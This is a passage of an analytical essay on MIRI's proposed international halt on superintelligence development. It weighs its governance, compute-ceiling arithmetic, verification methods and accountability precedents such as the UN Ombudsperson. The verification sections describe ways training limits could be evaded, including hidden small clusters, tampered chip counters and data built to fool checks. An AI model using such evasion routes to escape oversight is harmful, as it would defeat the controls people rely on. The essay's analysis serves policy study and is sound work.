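No article in the draft says when the halt ends. In the accompanying text, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it. Safety researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problem of giving AI systems reliable goals, and there should be an established consensus that their methods will work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

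These conditions would not bind the Council. Ending the halt would require the United States and China to agree, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it had fallen behind in AI and the halt protected it. The two governments could also lift the ban too early, or launch a risky joint project, over the objections of all other members, because the draft lets them amend the agreement for everyone. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years but would have no power to change anything.

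Even an honest council would find the evidence hard to judge. Researchers would gather most of it on models that already exist or that fall below the ceiling, and a method that works on those might fail on a far more capable system. The biologists of the 1970s could test the dangers they feared on mice in a secure laboratory. There may be no equally safe way to test a superintelligence, so somebody would eventually have to decide to go ahead on incomplete evidence. The experts advising on that decision would have interests of their own, since AI companies would lose money every year the halt continued and some safety researchers would owe their jobs to it.

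The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a different test in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The public support condition addresses the complaint that the scientists at Asilomar were judges in their own case. But the statement doesn't explain how to measure support worldwide, including in countries where people can't speak freely.

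A modest improvement to MIRI's draft would be to write the conditions for lifting the halt into an article and have independent scientists report at each review conference on whether they had been met. The Council would then have to respond to the report in public. The two governments could still refuse to lift the halt, but it would be harder to do so without giving a reason.

### How the authors answer the charges

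Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They mainly reply that carrying on as now is more dangerous to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to prepare for that.

This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon and would otherwise do nothing. It doesn't show that the halt needs this design, because a halt with a broader council and better protection for researchers would prevent the same concentration of power. The four researchers point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts some research. These precedents make their measures look feasible but don't show that they are harmless. The researchers mention narrow legal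 authority, multilateral controls and transparency as possible safeguards, and leave most of the details to governments.

They answer the fairness objection by saying that the Council reflects where power over AI lies. Members would also benefit, because they could keep and buy AI chips while non-members could not. MIRI's post adds access to shared computing for beneficial uses and help with costs for poorer countries. But the proposal also includes trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans for countries that hold out, so some members would join to avoid these penalties. If the two founders remained alone on the Council, the United States would be the only democracy with a vote.

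The claim that a small council is needed for speed is doubtful. The draft lets the technical body's director change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. The ozone treaty requires a separate majority of developing countries for decisions, yet its members have tightened its limits within months. A wider council could therefore take over the slower decisions, including when to end the halt, without delaying the urgent ones.

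### Less coercive designs

One alternative is a framework convention, a treaty that sets out shared aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Governments signed a convention of this kind in Vienna in 1985 without agreeing to cut any gas, and the Montreal Protocol grew out of it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2024, in which states could begin by sharing evidence and add limits as the danger became clearer. The drawback is that this approach can be slow. The world's emissions kept rising for decades after governments signed the 1992 climate convention. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the first strict protocol might come too late.

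Belfield's plan relies more on national regulators. Companies would have to report their largest training runs and assess the risks beforehand, and they might eventually need permission to start a run or release a model. The rules would initially cover runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and this threshold would rise over time so that they affected only a few companies. An international agency would check that each country's rules were adequate, promote research and share its benefits. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips.

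| | MIRI's agreement | Framework convention | Agency with national regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would officials watch? | Chips, training runs and researchers | Whatever each protocol covers | Large data centres and the biggest training runs |
| Who would agree? | The United States and China, then others under growing pressure | Each state, protocol by protocol | States that want advanced chips |
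| Who could change or stop it? | The United States and China together | The members of each protocol | Governments, within the agency's standards |
| What useful work might be lost? | New large models, better training methods and more efficient chips | Little at first | Runs that regulators refuse, and AI work in countries without approval |

Belfield's plan leaves ordinary researchers alone and lets most useful work continue, but it is not neutral between countries. It also envisages a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies, and puts agreements with their adversaries last. China would have little reason to trust an agency that grew out of such an alliance.

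The main disagreement between Belfield and MIRI is about testing. Belfield's regulators would allow a large model if evaluations showed it was acceptably safe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to make an advanced AI safe, and that the danger might become apparent only when it was too late to stop the system. If tests can reliably identify danger in time, Belfield's plan offers much of the protection of a halt with far fewer drawbacks, but otherwise a licence would give false reassurance.

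### The politics of 2025 and 2026

When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version of their proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. They argue that no government would race to build something it believed would kill its own people, and that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. A leader who saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might gamble, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are far worse. Their argument therefore depends on persuading leaders about the odds. Hiroshima was part of the reason governments took nuclear weapons seriously, and there is no comparable evidence about superintelligence.

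Some laboratory heads want to slow down but not stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors, and called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between firms on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The proposal for outside evaluators is more reassuring than the one for coordination between firms, which could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

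If Amodei is right, the gap in MIRI's draft has grown since 2025. The draft lets people keep running existing models, partly because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that a halt that began after AI could automate much of its own development would need more invasive controls, covering the use of models as well as training.

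The United States government rejects an international authority. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. He argued that a good future with AI would come from free citizens and sovereign nations, not bureaucratic management. A year later Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September 2026 he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord, which no court can enforce, on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight.

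The same government has been willing to talk to China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, which China calls simply an AI dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. Scher and colleagues recommend such communication channels as an early step, well before any limits on training. The channels also fit the American position, because talks create no authority over either government.

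In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence and can't make rules. It could still help a future agreement, as the ozone treaty's panels help that treaty, because governments deciding whether to begin or end a halt would need scientific advice from people not chosen by Washington or Beijing alone.

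## How far the monitoring of AI would have to reach

Scher and colleagues propose limiting AI training by the amount of computation it uses. For now, this would keep most of the monitoring inside large data centres. But the halt they propose might last for decades, and every year researchers find ways to get the same ability out of fewer chips. How closely officials would eventually have to watch laboratories, offices and homes depends largely on the pace of that progress.

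### What an inspector can see from outside

AI chips come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and that three firms make the fast memory used with them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could therefore track new chips by dealing with a small number of companies.

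Large data centres also stand out. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. A program that sorted satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The times in this table assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, though less precise arithmetic can more than double that speed.

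| Number of H100s | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 9.5 months |
| 1 | Nothing | 79 years |

Satellites could not enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ even on the first day, because a cluster that fits in a container could break it within a year. Sales records matter more. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips whose owners work hard to hide them. An agreement would have to begin with a thorough search for existing chips. After that, officials would have much less to look for if no new chips went missing.

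### A ceiling that has to fall

A regulator who wants to cover only a few leading companies can let the threshold rise over time, as Belfield proposes. A ceiling that has to keep everybody below a fixed level of ability must fall instead, because better methods reach that level with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the ceiling after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the ceiling at the start. Take the draft agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, the ceiling after five years is 10²⁴ / 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁰. A single chip that needs 79 years for the original amount would need about four months to perform 4 × 10²¹ operations and four days to perform 1.3 × 10²⁰.

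Small clusters become a problem sooner. The draft lets owners keep 16 H100s undeclared, and these would at first need about two years to break the ban. If efficiency triples each year and officials lower the ceiling to match, the same chips could exceed it in eight months after the first reduction, and in under three months after the second. Officials would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters along with the ceiling.

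Nobody knows g well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a gain of about threefold a year in the cost of running models. For training, a widely used 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues also found threefold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found about sixfold, with a very wide margin of error. At the low end, Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and found about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, and projects about 20 for the following year. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is now about 10, with an 80 percent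 chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Yearly gain | Source | Ceiling after five years | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 9.5 × 10²² | 7.6 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7 hours |
| 20 | MIRI | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes |

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so researchers have to fit trends to data from a handful of models. The estimates also measure different things. Some include the gain from training a small model on the answers of a larger one, which in one early case preserved 97 percent of the larger model's ability using 3 percent of the computation. This method would still work during a halt, since the large models already exist.

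The bottom rows are hard to take literally. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and he doubts that better algorithms alone could explain this. Such rates may not last another five years, but even a threefold yearly gain is enough to undermine a fixed ceiling.

Someone also has to choose each new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. Because tests of what a model can do are still imprecise, the paper also suggests a large safety margin. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provides for a review at least once a year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year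 and reviews are annual, the cap will be almost six times too high just before each review.

### What might slow the fall

Limits on research are the most direct remedy. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress fell in proportion, five years would bring only half a year's worth of gains at the former rate. With threefold yearly gains, the ceiling would then have to fall by a factor of 1.7 instead of 243. With sixfold gains, it would have to fall by a factor of 2.4 instead of 7,776.

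This is probably too hopeful. The remaining researchers would presumably try the most promising ideas first, so progress might fall by less than effort does. The threat of prison also would not deter AI systems that do research. Many useful experiments are small, too. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

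The ceiling itself may slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In an example Epoch AI gives from the same research, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gains of this kind should stop if nobody may train larger models, which would make the lower estimates of g more relevant to a halt than the higher ones. However, the experiments only went up to about 10¹⁸ operations, and better training data might keep raising efficiency at any size.

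Another reply is that capable systems need chips to run as well as to train. A company serving millions of customers, or a laboratory running thousands of copies of an AI researcher, does need a large data centre that inspectors can find. But a single dangerous copy may need only a few chips, even if the model was trained on 10,000 or 100,000, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards.

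Control of the chip supply holds up better, because officials can follow each new chip however low the ceiling is. But it doesn't cover chips already sold, and under a very low ceiling, simpler chips from factories that are easier to hide might eventually matter too. Growth in the total number of chips is also a problem, even if officials know where they all are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals who pause AI development while the computing power installed in each country doubles every six months. In its main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. The other side would then have less time to react and would have to pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least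 one of the two countries. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the months are not forecasts. But his model gives a good reason to cap chip production as well as track where chips go. The draft agreement allows such a cap but does not require one.

### What each method would reveal

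Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually confirm compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. Ansari (2026) is more cautious about the technology. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, he rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

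| Method | What officials learn | Whom it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Firms, and states with military data centres | Feasible for new chips, hard for old ones |
| Cloud records and identity checks | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Firms and some individuals | Billing records exist, and identity checks could follow soon |
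| Power meters and satellites | How large a site is and how hard it works | Firms and states | Ready for large sites |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Operations performed, and possibly the program and model | Firms, and users if the design is careless | Needs years of development |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Firms, and users if the design is careless | Needs development and testing |
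| Inspection on site | Equipment, records and layout | Firms, their staff and states | Ready, with many precedents |
| Staff interviews | What employees know | Employees | Ready, but liars may go undetected |
| Whistleblowers | What an insider chooses to report | The people accused | Ready, but depends on someone speaking up |

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses for billing. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from such records and data on power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work.

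The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If efficiency tripled every year for eight years, the ceiling would fall more than six-thousandfold, so secure meters might become widespread only after dangerous training had moved to clusters too small to monitor. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are similarly limited, because they cover training that uses thousands of chips for months. A thousand chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, which is above the draft agreement's ceiling.

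States worry that the monitoring devices themselves could be used to spy on them. American intelligence could exploit a network tap in a Chinese data centre, as it reportedly exploited UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet each device and restrict what it can transmit.

Whistleblower schemes intrude least on innocent people, since officials collect nothing until somebody comes forward. Scher's model is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who informs on an autocracy would take a far greater risk than an American banker, and Scher suggests that an offer of asylum should also cover her family.

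### Checking a training run without seeing the model

A developer will not hand its model, data and code to a rival's inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe tools that could make this unnecessary. A simple version would work like this:

1. At regular points during training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of its model, data and code and gives it to the inspectors. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the originals, and nobody can reconstruct the originals from it.
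2. The inspectors then pick a few stretches of the run at random.
3. The developer loads the material for those stretches onto a small, sealed cluster that both sides have examined.
4. The cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the results match the fingerprints and whether the run obeyed the rules.
5. The inspectors compare the declared total with power readings from the data centre. If the building did more work than the declared runs explain, the developer has to account for the rest.

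The inspectors never see the model or anyone's data. But chips do not always give the same answer twice, so the sealed cluster has to distinguish harmless differences from cheating. A developer might also design data that passes the test while hiding a different purpose. And both governments would have to trust the sealed cluster, which nobody has yet built for this use.

Arms control has used narrow checks of this kind before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A detector measured the neutrons each one gave off, so inspectors did not need to study the warhead's design. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has no comparable measurement of whether a system will do harm. Even if a check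 showed that a run stayed below the ceiling, the ceiling could still be too high.

### Where watching buildings becomes watching people

Registries, power meters and sealed clusters apply to machines that companies own. Using them is verification in the sense used here, as long as officials use the results only to check the agreement. Interviews involve individuals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff about their work, and few people would call that spying.

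The balance changes when officials monitor people instead of machines. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors, sting operations, and secure offices where staff may not bring their own phones. He doesn't recommend all of them, and he warns that bad actors could use some for political repression. Lie detectors look especially bad, because scientists have not established that they work for screening, and a nervous but honest researcher could fall under suspicion. His proposal for search warrants is better. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve each search, so officials would need a reason to suspect someone before looking through her files.

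Monitoring what people type to chatbots would affect far more people. Governments may be tempted to do it once a model can do AI research itself, because a ban on training would then no longer stop progress. Scher describes software that would scan users' questions and the model's answers for prohibited work. Companies already scan for misuse under their own rules, but here they would also have to satisfy foreign inspectors that they had missed nothing. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT alone probably has close to a billion weekly users. If they held a billion conversations a week and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000 (an invented rate), officials would have to read 10,000 innocent conversations every week. This would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras, but it would still be surveillance of the general public.

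A less intrusive option on Scher's list is to make chips run only approved models. Inspectors would then know which model was running without needing to know what anyone asked it. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and music, which people have often broken. Restricting chips this way is still better to try first, because most users would keep their privacy even if a few people got around the restriction.

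The last step would be to inspect home computers. Suppose a good graphics card does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a quarter of the speed assumed for an H100. It performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ falls to that level after about twelve years if efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, five years if it triples, and three if it grows sixfold. The real date would probably be later, because one card has too little memory to train a large model in the usual way. Barnett argues that control through computation would probably become infeasible at some point, for example when a dangerous model can be trained on a single consumer card.

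Monitoring that stops at data centres could work for a few years, or for a decade or more if research limits succeed or efficiency grows slowly. Governments could decide in advance what happens after that. The agreement could set the minimum size of cluster that officials may inspect and require every member to ratify any reduction in that size. The halt would then weaken as methods improved, but national parliaments rather than the inspectorate would decide whether inspectors could enter people's homes.

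## What holds international bodies to account

Accountability means that others judge what an institution has done and can penalize it for breaking its rules. It comes after the institution acts, whereas a parliamentary vote limits an inspectorate beforehand. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, identify seven mechanisms that already hold international bodies, firms and governments to account. The last column of this table applies them to a security body that keeps secrets.

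| Mechanism | Who judges | Cost of failing | Does it work on secret activities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | Lost pay, powers or job | Yes, if the superiors know about them |
| Supervisory | Member states | Narrower powers, or dismissal of the head | Yes, for states that see the secrets |
| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget | Yes, but it is a blunt tool |
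| Legal | Courts | Anything from lost authority to prison | Only if judges can see the evidence |
| Market | Investors and customers | Lost sales or dearer credit | Hardly, since an inspectorate sells nothing |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Lost cooperation | Partly, if some peers have clearance |
| Public reputation | Other institutions and the public | Lost prestige | Only after a leak |

The first four mechanisms rely mainly on whoever gave the institution its powers. The market, peer and reputational mechanisms let outsiders take part, but Grant and Keohane note that these require widely available information. Secrecy therefore leaves a control body answerable to governments and hardly anyone else.

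This would exaggerate an existing bias. Grant and Keohane argue that states supervise multilateral organisations closely, although critics often call these organisations unaccountable, and that powerful states are much less accountable to outsiders. They cite a 2003 rating of 18 organisations that found no significant difference in accountability between multilateral bodies, companies and campaign groups. Keohane (2007), in *Governance and Legitimacy*, observes that almost every institution is accountable to someone, even if only to a gangster behind the scenes. The problem is that multilateral bodies answer mainly to powerful states. The removal of José Bustani from the OPCW shows supervisory accountability working as designed, with fiscal accountability as a secondary factor.

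In Iraq, most of the mechanisms for holding UNSCOM to account failed. Its chairmen reportedly did not know about the hidden antennas, so they could not discipline anyone for hiding them. The Security Council supervised UNSCOM, but its members included the state accused of hiding the antennas. Reputation worked as a check only after officials talked to a newspaper, three years after the operation reportedly began.

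Making a body answer to everyone it affects is also difficult. Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who buys petrol could then claim a say in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A worldwide halt to a technology would affect everyone. It is much easier to identify the people targeted by a particular order, such as the owner of a laboratory ordered to close, and national law already has procedures to protect them.

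### Notice, reasons and review

*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) traces how such procedures are spreading to international bodies. It defines global administrative law as the principles and practices that make these bodies more accountable, particularly through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. Under such law, the laboratory owner would learn what officials allege, have a chance to answer, receive written reasons and be able to appeal to somebody who did not make the decision.

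Kingsbury and colleagues count the IAEA, the supervision of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Security Council's committees as administration, because much of their work is neither making treaties nor settling disputes between states. They call global administrative law embryonic, and it has no code or court of its own. Its rules can develop when national or European law extends to international bodies' decisions, or when the bodies adopt procedures themselves. The Security Council's sanctions against suspected terrorists led to both.

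In 1999 the Council ordered every state to freeze the assets of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. It soon extended the order to Osama bin Laden and his associates. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides whom to blacklist. Buchanan and Keohane mention these blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals.

In October 2001, weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. It did not hear him or show him the evidence, and no court could try a case against the United Nations. But the European Union had put the sanctions into effect through its own regulation, so Kadi challenged the regulation. A lower European court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to interfere, because obligations to the United Nations took priority.

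The European Court of Justice disagreed, and in September 2008 it annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and a foundation based in Sweden, because the EU had given them neither the reasons for the freeze nor a way to contest it. The judges stressed that they were reviewing a European law, not the Security Council's resolution.

Parts of the judgment would suit the control of a dangerous technology. The court accepted that officials could freeze people's money without warning, since a warning would let the owners move it, but it required officials to give reasons and a hearing afterwards. It also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. Officials could likewise seal a laboratory without warning, give reasons within days and keep it sealed during a quick review.

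The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and listed him again. European judges annulled this listing too, in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld their decision in 2013 because the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations that were specific enough to examine. By then the United Nations committee had taken him off its own list, where he had been for 11 years.

Courts can constrain an international body by ruling against the governments that carry out its orders, but only where judges are independent. A laboratory in an autocracy would not have that protection from its courts. If one country's courts annulled an order that every other country enforced, the forbidden work could also move there.

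### The Ombudsperson

Other courts and several governments were also pressing the Council to change its procedure. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official to whom listed people can apply for removal. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and set out the arguments, and removal still required all 15 members to agree. In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson recommend removal. The name then comes off within 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

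Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who later became Ombudsperson, gives the dates of one successful petition in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (2024). Yassine Chekkouri's case began in June 2023. The Ombudsperson had six months to gather information from governments and submitted a report four months later. He presented it to the committee in June 2024, and the committee removed Chekkouri from its sanctions list in August, 14 months after the case began.

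Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*, reports that the office had accepted 112 petitions by that date. The committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list.

Petitions have become less likely to succeed. According to a report to the UN Security Council (2018), 57 had been granted and 17 refused by August 2018, a success rate of 77 percent. Of the 31 decided between then and March 2025, 15 succeeded, or 48 percent. Perhaps the most clearly mistaken listings were removed first, or perhaps governments now defend their listings better. The public can't check either explanation, because the reports on individual cases are confidential.

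The Ombudsperson considers whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for keeping a person on the list, and does not review the original decision. Somebody who once supported al-Qaida and later broke with it could succeed even if the original listing was justified, so the 72 successful petitions do not prove that the committee was wrong in all 72 cases.

Malanjum acknowledges other weaknesses. The committee still lists people without hearing them. Governments can ignore his questions, and in the two cases completed in mid-2024, seven states did not reply. His office depends on the UN Secretariat for staff and money, and it has no deputy to protect its independence if the Ombudsperson leaves. In one case, he could not interview a petitioner on time because there was no money for the trip. If someone applies again, permanent members of the Council can read his earlier reports on that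 person, but elected members may not have access to them. The office covers only this list, so people under other UN sanctions can't use it.

In March 2025 Malanjum announced that he would resign from 1 October. He had wanted to discuss publishing edited reports on successful cases with the committee's next chair, but the Council had not yet appointed one. The committee again had no chair in February 2026, as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) shows. It still added another name to its list in March, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026).

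A control body that has to keep secrets can learn most from how the Ombudsperson handles evidence. The office has 22 standing arrangements with governments for seeing classified information. Since June 2024, petitioners have received its full report, with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. A similar reviewer could read the intelligence behind a laboratory's closure and tell the owner as much as possible. But 14 months would be far too long for a small company with staff to pay.

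### The regimes compared

None of the arms-control or technology treaties gives private persons anything like the Ombudsperson.

| Regime | What officials watch | How states agreed | Who can revise it | Right to leave | Review open to individuals | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and sites | Mostly freely, on unequal terms | A majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states | Three months' notice | None | Little from inspection, some from export controls |
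| Inspections in Iraq | Any site, records and staff | As a defeated state under sanctions | The Security Council | None | None | Little from inspection, much from sanctions |
| Chemical weapons | Chemicals, plants and records | Freely, under some trade pressure | A conference at which any member can block an amendment | 90 days' notice | A tribunal for the OPCW's own staff | Little |
| Biological weapons | Nothing | Freely | All members, in practice | Three months' notice | None | None known |
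| Psychedelic drugs | Drugs, laboratories and, through national police, users | Freely | Two-thirds of a 53-state commission, for the lists | At least six months' notice | None internationally | Years of research, mostly through national rules |
| Gene-modified crops | Shipments of modified organisms | Freely | Each country decides on its own imports | One year's notice | An exporter may ask for a new decision | Some, through national and European decisions |
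| Ozone | Gases, trade and the air | Freely, under trade pressure | Two-thirds, including majorities of richer and poorer states | One year's notice | None | Little |

How far monitoring reached into private life depended mostly on what officials had to find. Inspectors looking for uranium or chemical tanks rarely had to follow anybody, whereas police can't enforce a ban on drugs without searching people. Iraq is the exception, because governments helping the inspectors carried out surveillance there.

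National decisions, such as slow drug licensing and Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, caused most of the lost work. The clearest exception is India's shortage of reactor fuel, which a group of supplier states caused by acting together. Losses from national decisions still count against international control if a treaty gave cautious governments an excuse for those decisions, though it is hard to say how often that happened.

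A regime was easier to revise when fewer members could block a change. Members of the ozone treaty used its adjustment procedure to tighten limits within months, while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. Even with this procedure, the ozone treaty's members have left a damaging exemption for industrial uses in place. Members of the chemical weapons treaty got around its rigid amendment rule in 2018, when a majority voted to let inspectors name those responsible for attacks.

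Seven cases can't establish general laws. Even if each of the first five features in the table could take only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table covers seven at most. The cases also aren't independent, because the same great powers shaped most of them and later designers learned from earlier failures, as UNMOVIC's designers did from UNSCOM's. All seven are well known and were chosen because they bear on the dispute over control, and another selection might have given different results.

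The selection also leaves out regimes that never began, such as the one proposed in the Baruch Plan. The surviving regimes mostly ban things that governments could do without, or let the strongest states keep their weapons. None of them shows how the great powers would behave under a ban on something that each believed could decide its future.

### Expiry dates and narrow mandates

Critics of international control often propose sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless its supporters renew it. Yearly renewal worked well for the American methyl bromide exemption from the ozone rules, and the exemption gradually shrank to nothing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term was less successful, because the states without nuclear weapons traded away the leverage the term gave them at the first renewal.

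An expiry date can also end a safeguard, as it did when Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body investigating chemical attacks in Syria. The Ombudsperson's mandate lasts until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, whereas a name on the sanctions list stays there until somebody removes it. It would be safer to put expiry dates on restrictions and emergency powers, and to let reviewers continue unless a large majority votes to abolish them.

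Repeated renewals endanger a halt that may have to last decades, because any one of them could fail. If each renewal had a 95 percent chance of passing, a halt that needed ten would have only about a 60 percent chance of getting through them all (0.95^10). Allowing a simple majority to renew the halt, with no veto, would probably improve the odds. The halt could also lapse in stages, so that a single failed vote did not immediately allow the most dangerous work to resume.

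A narrow mandate protects people best when it limits what officials may learn or pass on, as the chemical inspectors' blinded instruments and UNMOVIC's one-way rule on intelligence did. Limits on where inspectors may look have a worse record, since they helped Iraq hide its uranium enrichment before 1991. An inspectorate can therefore have wide access to sites but little power over people, if it may use what it finds only to enforce the rule in question.

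### Who has to approve an order

Bostrom wanted several independent parties to approve any use of his surveillance system, but requiring their approval protects people only if some of them have a reason to refuse. The sanctions committee had a similar rule, under which any member could block a listing, and it still listed Kadi without hearing him. Governments had little reason to offend an ally on behalf of a foreign businessman, especially in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks.

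Much also depends on what happens when the parties can't agree. If they disagree about a challenge inspection, it goes ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but is blocked under MIRI's draft agreement on AI. When the Ombudsperson recommends taking a petitioner off the sanctions list, disagreement on the sanctions committee helps the petitioner.

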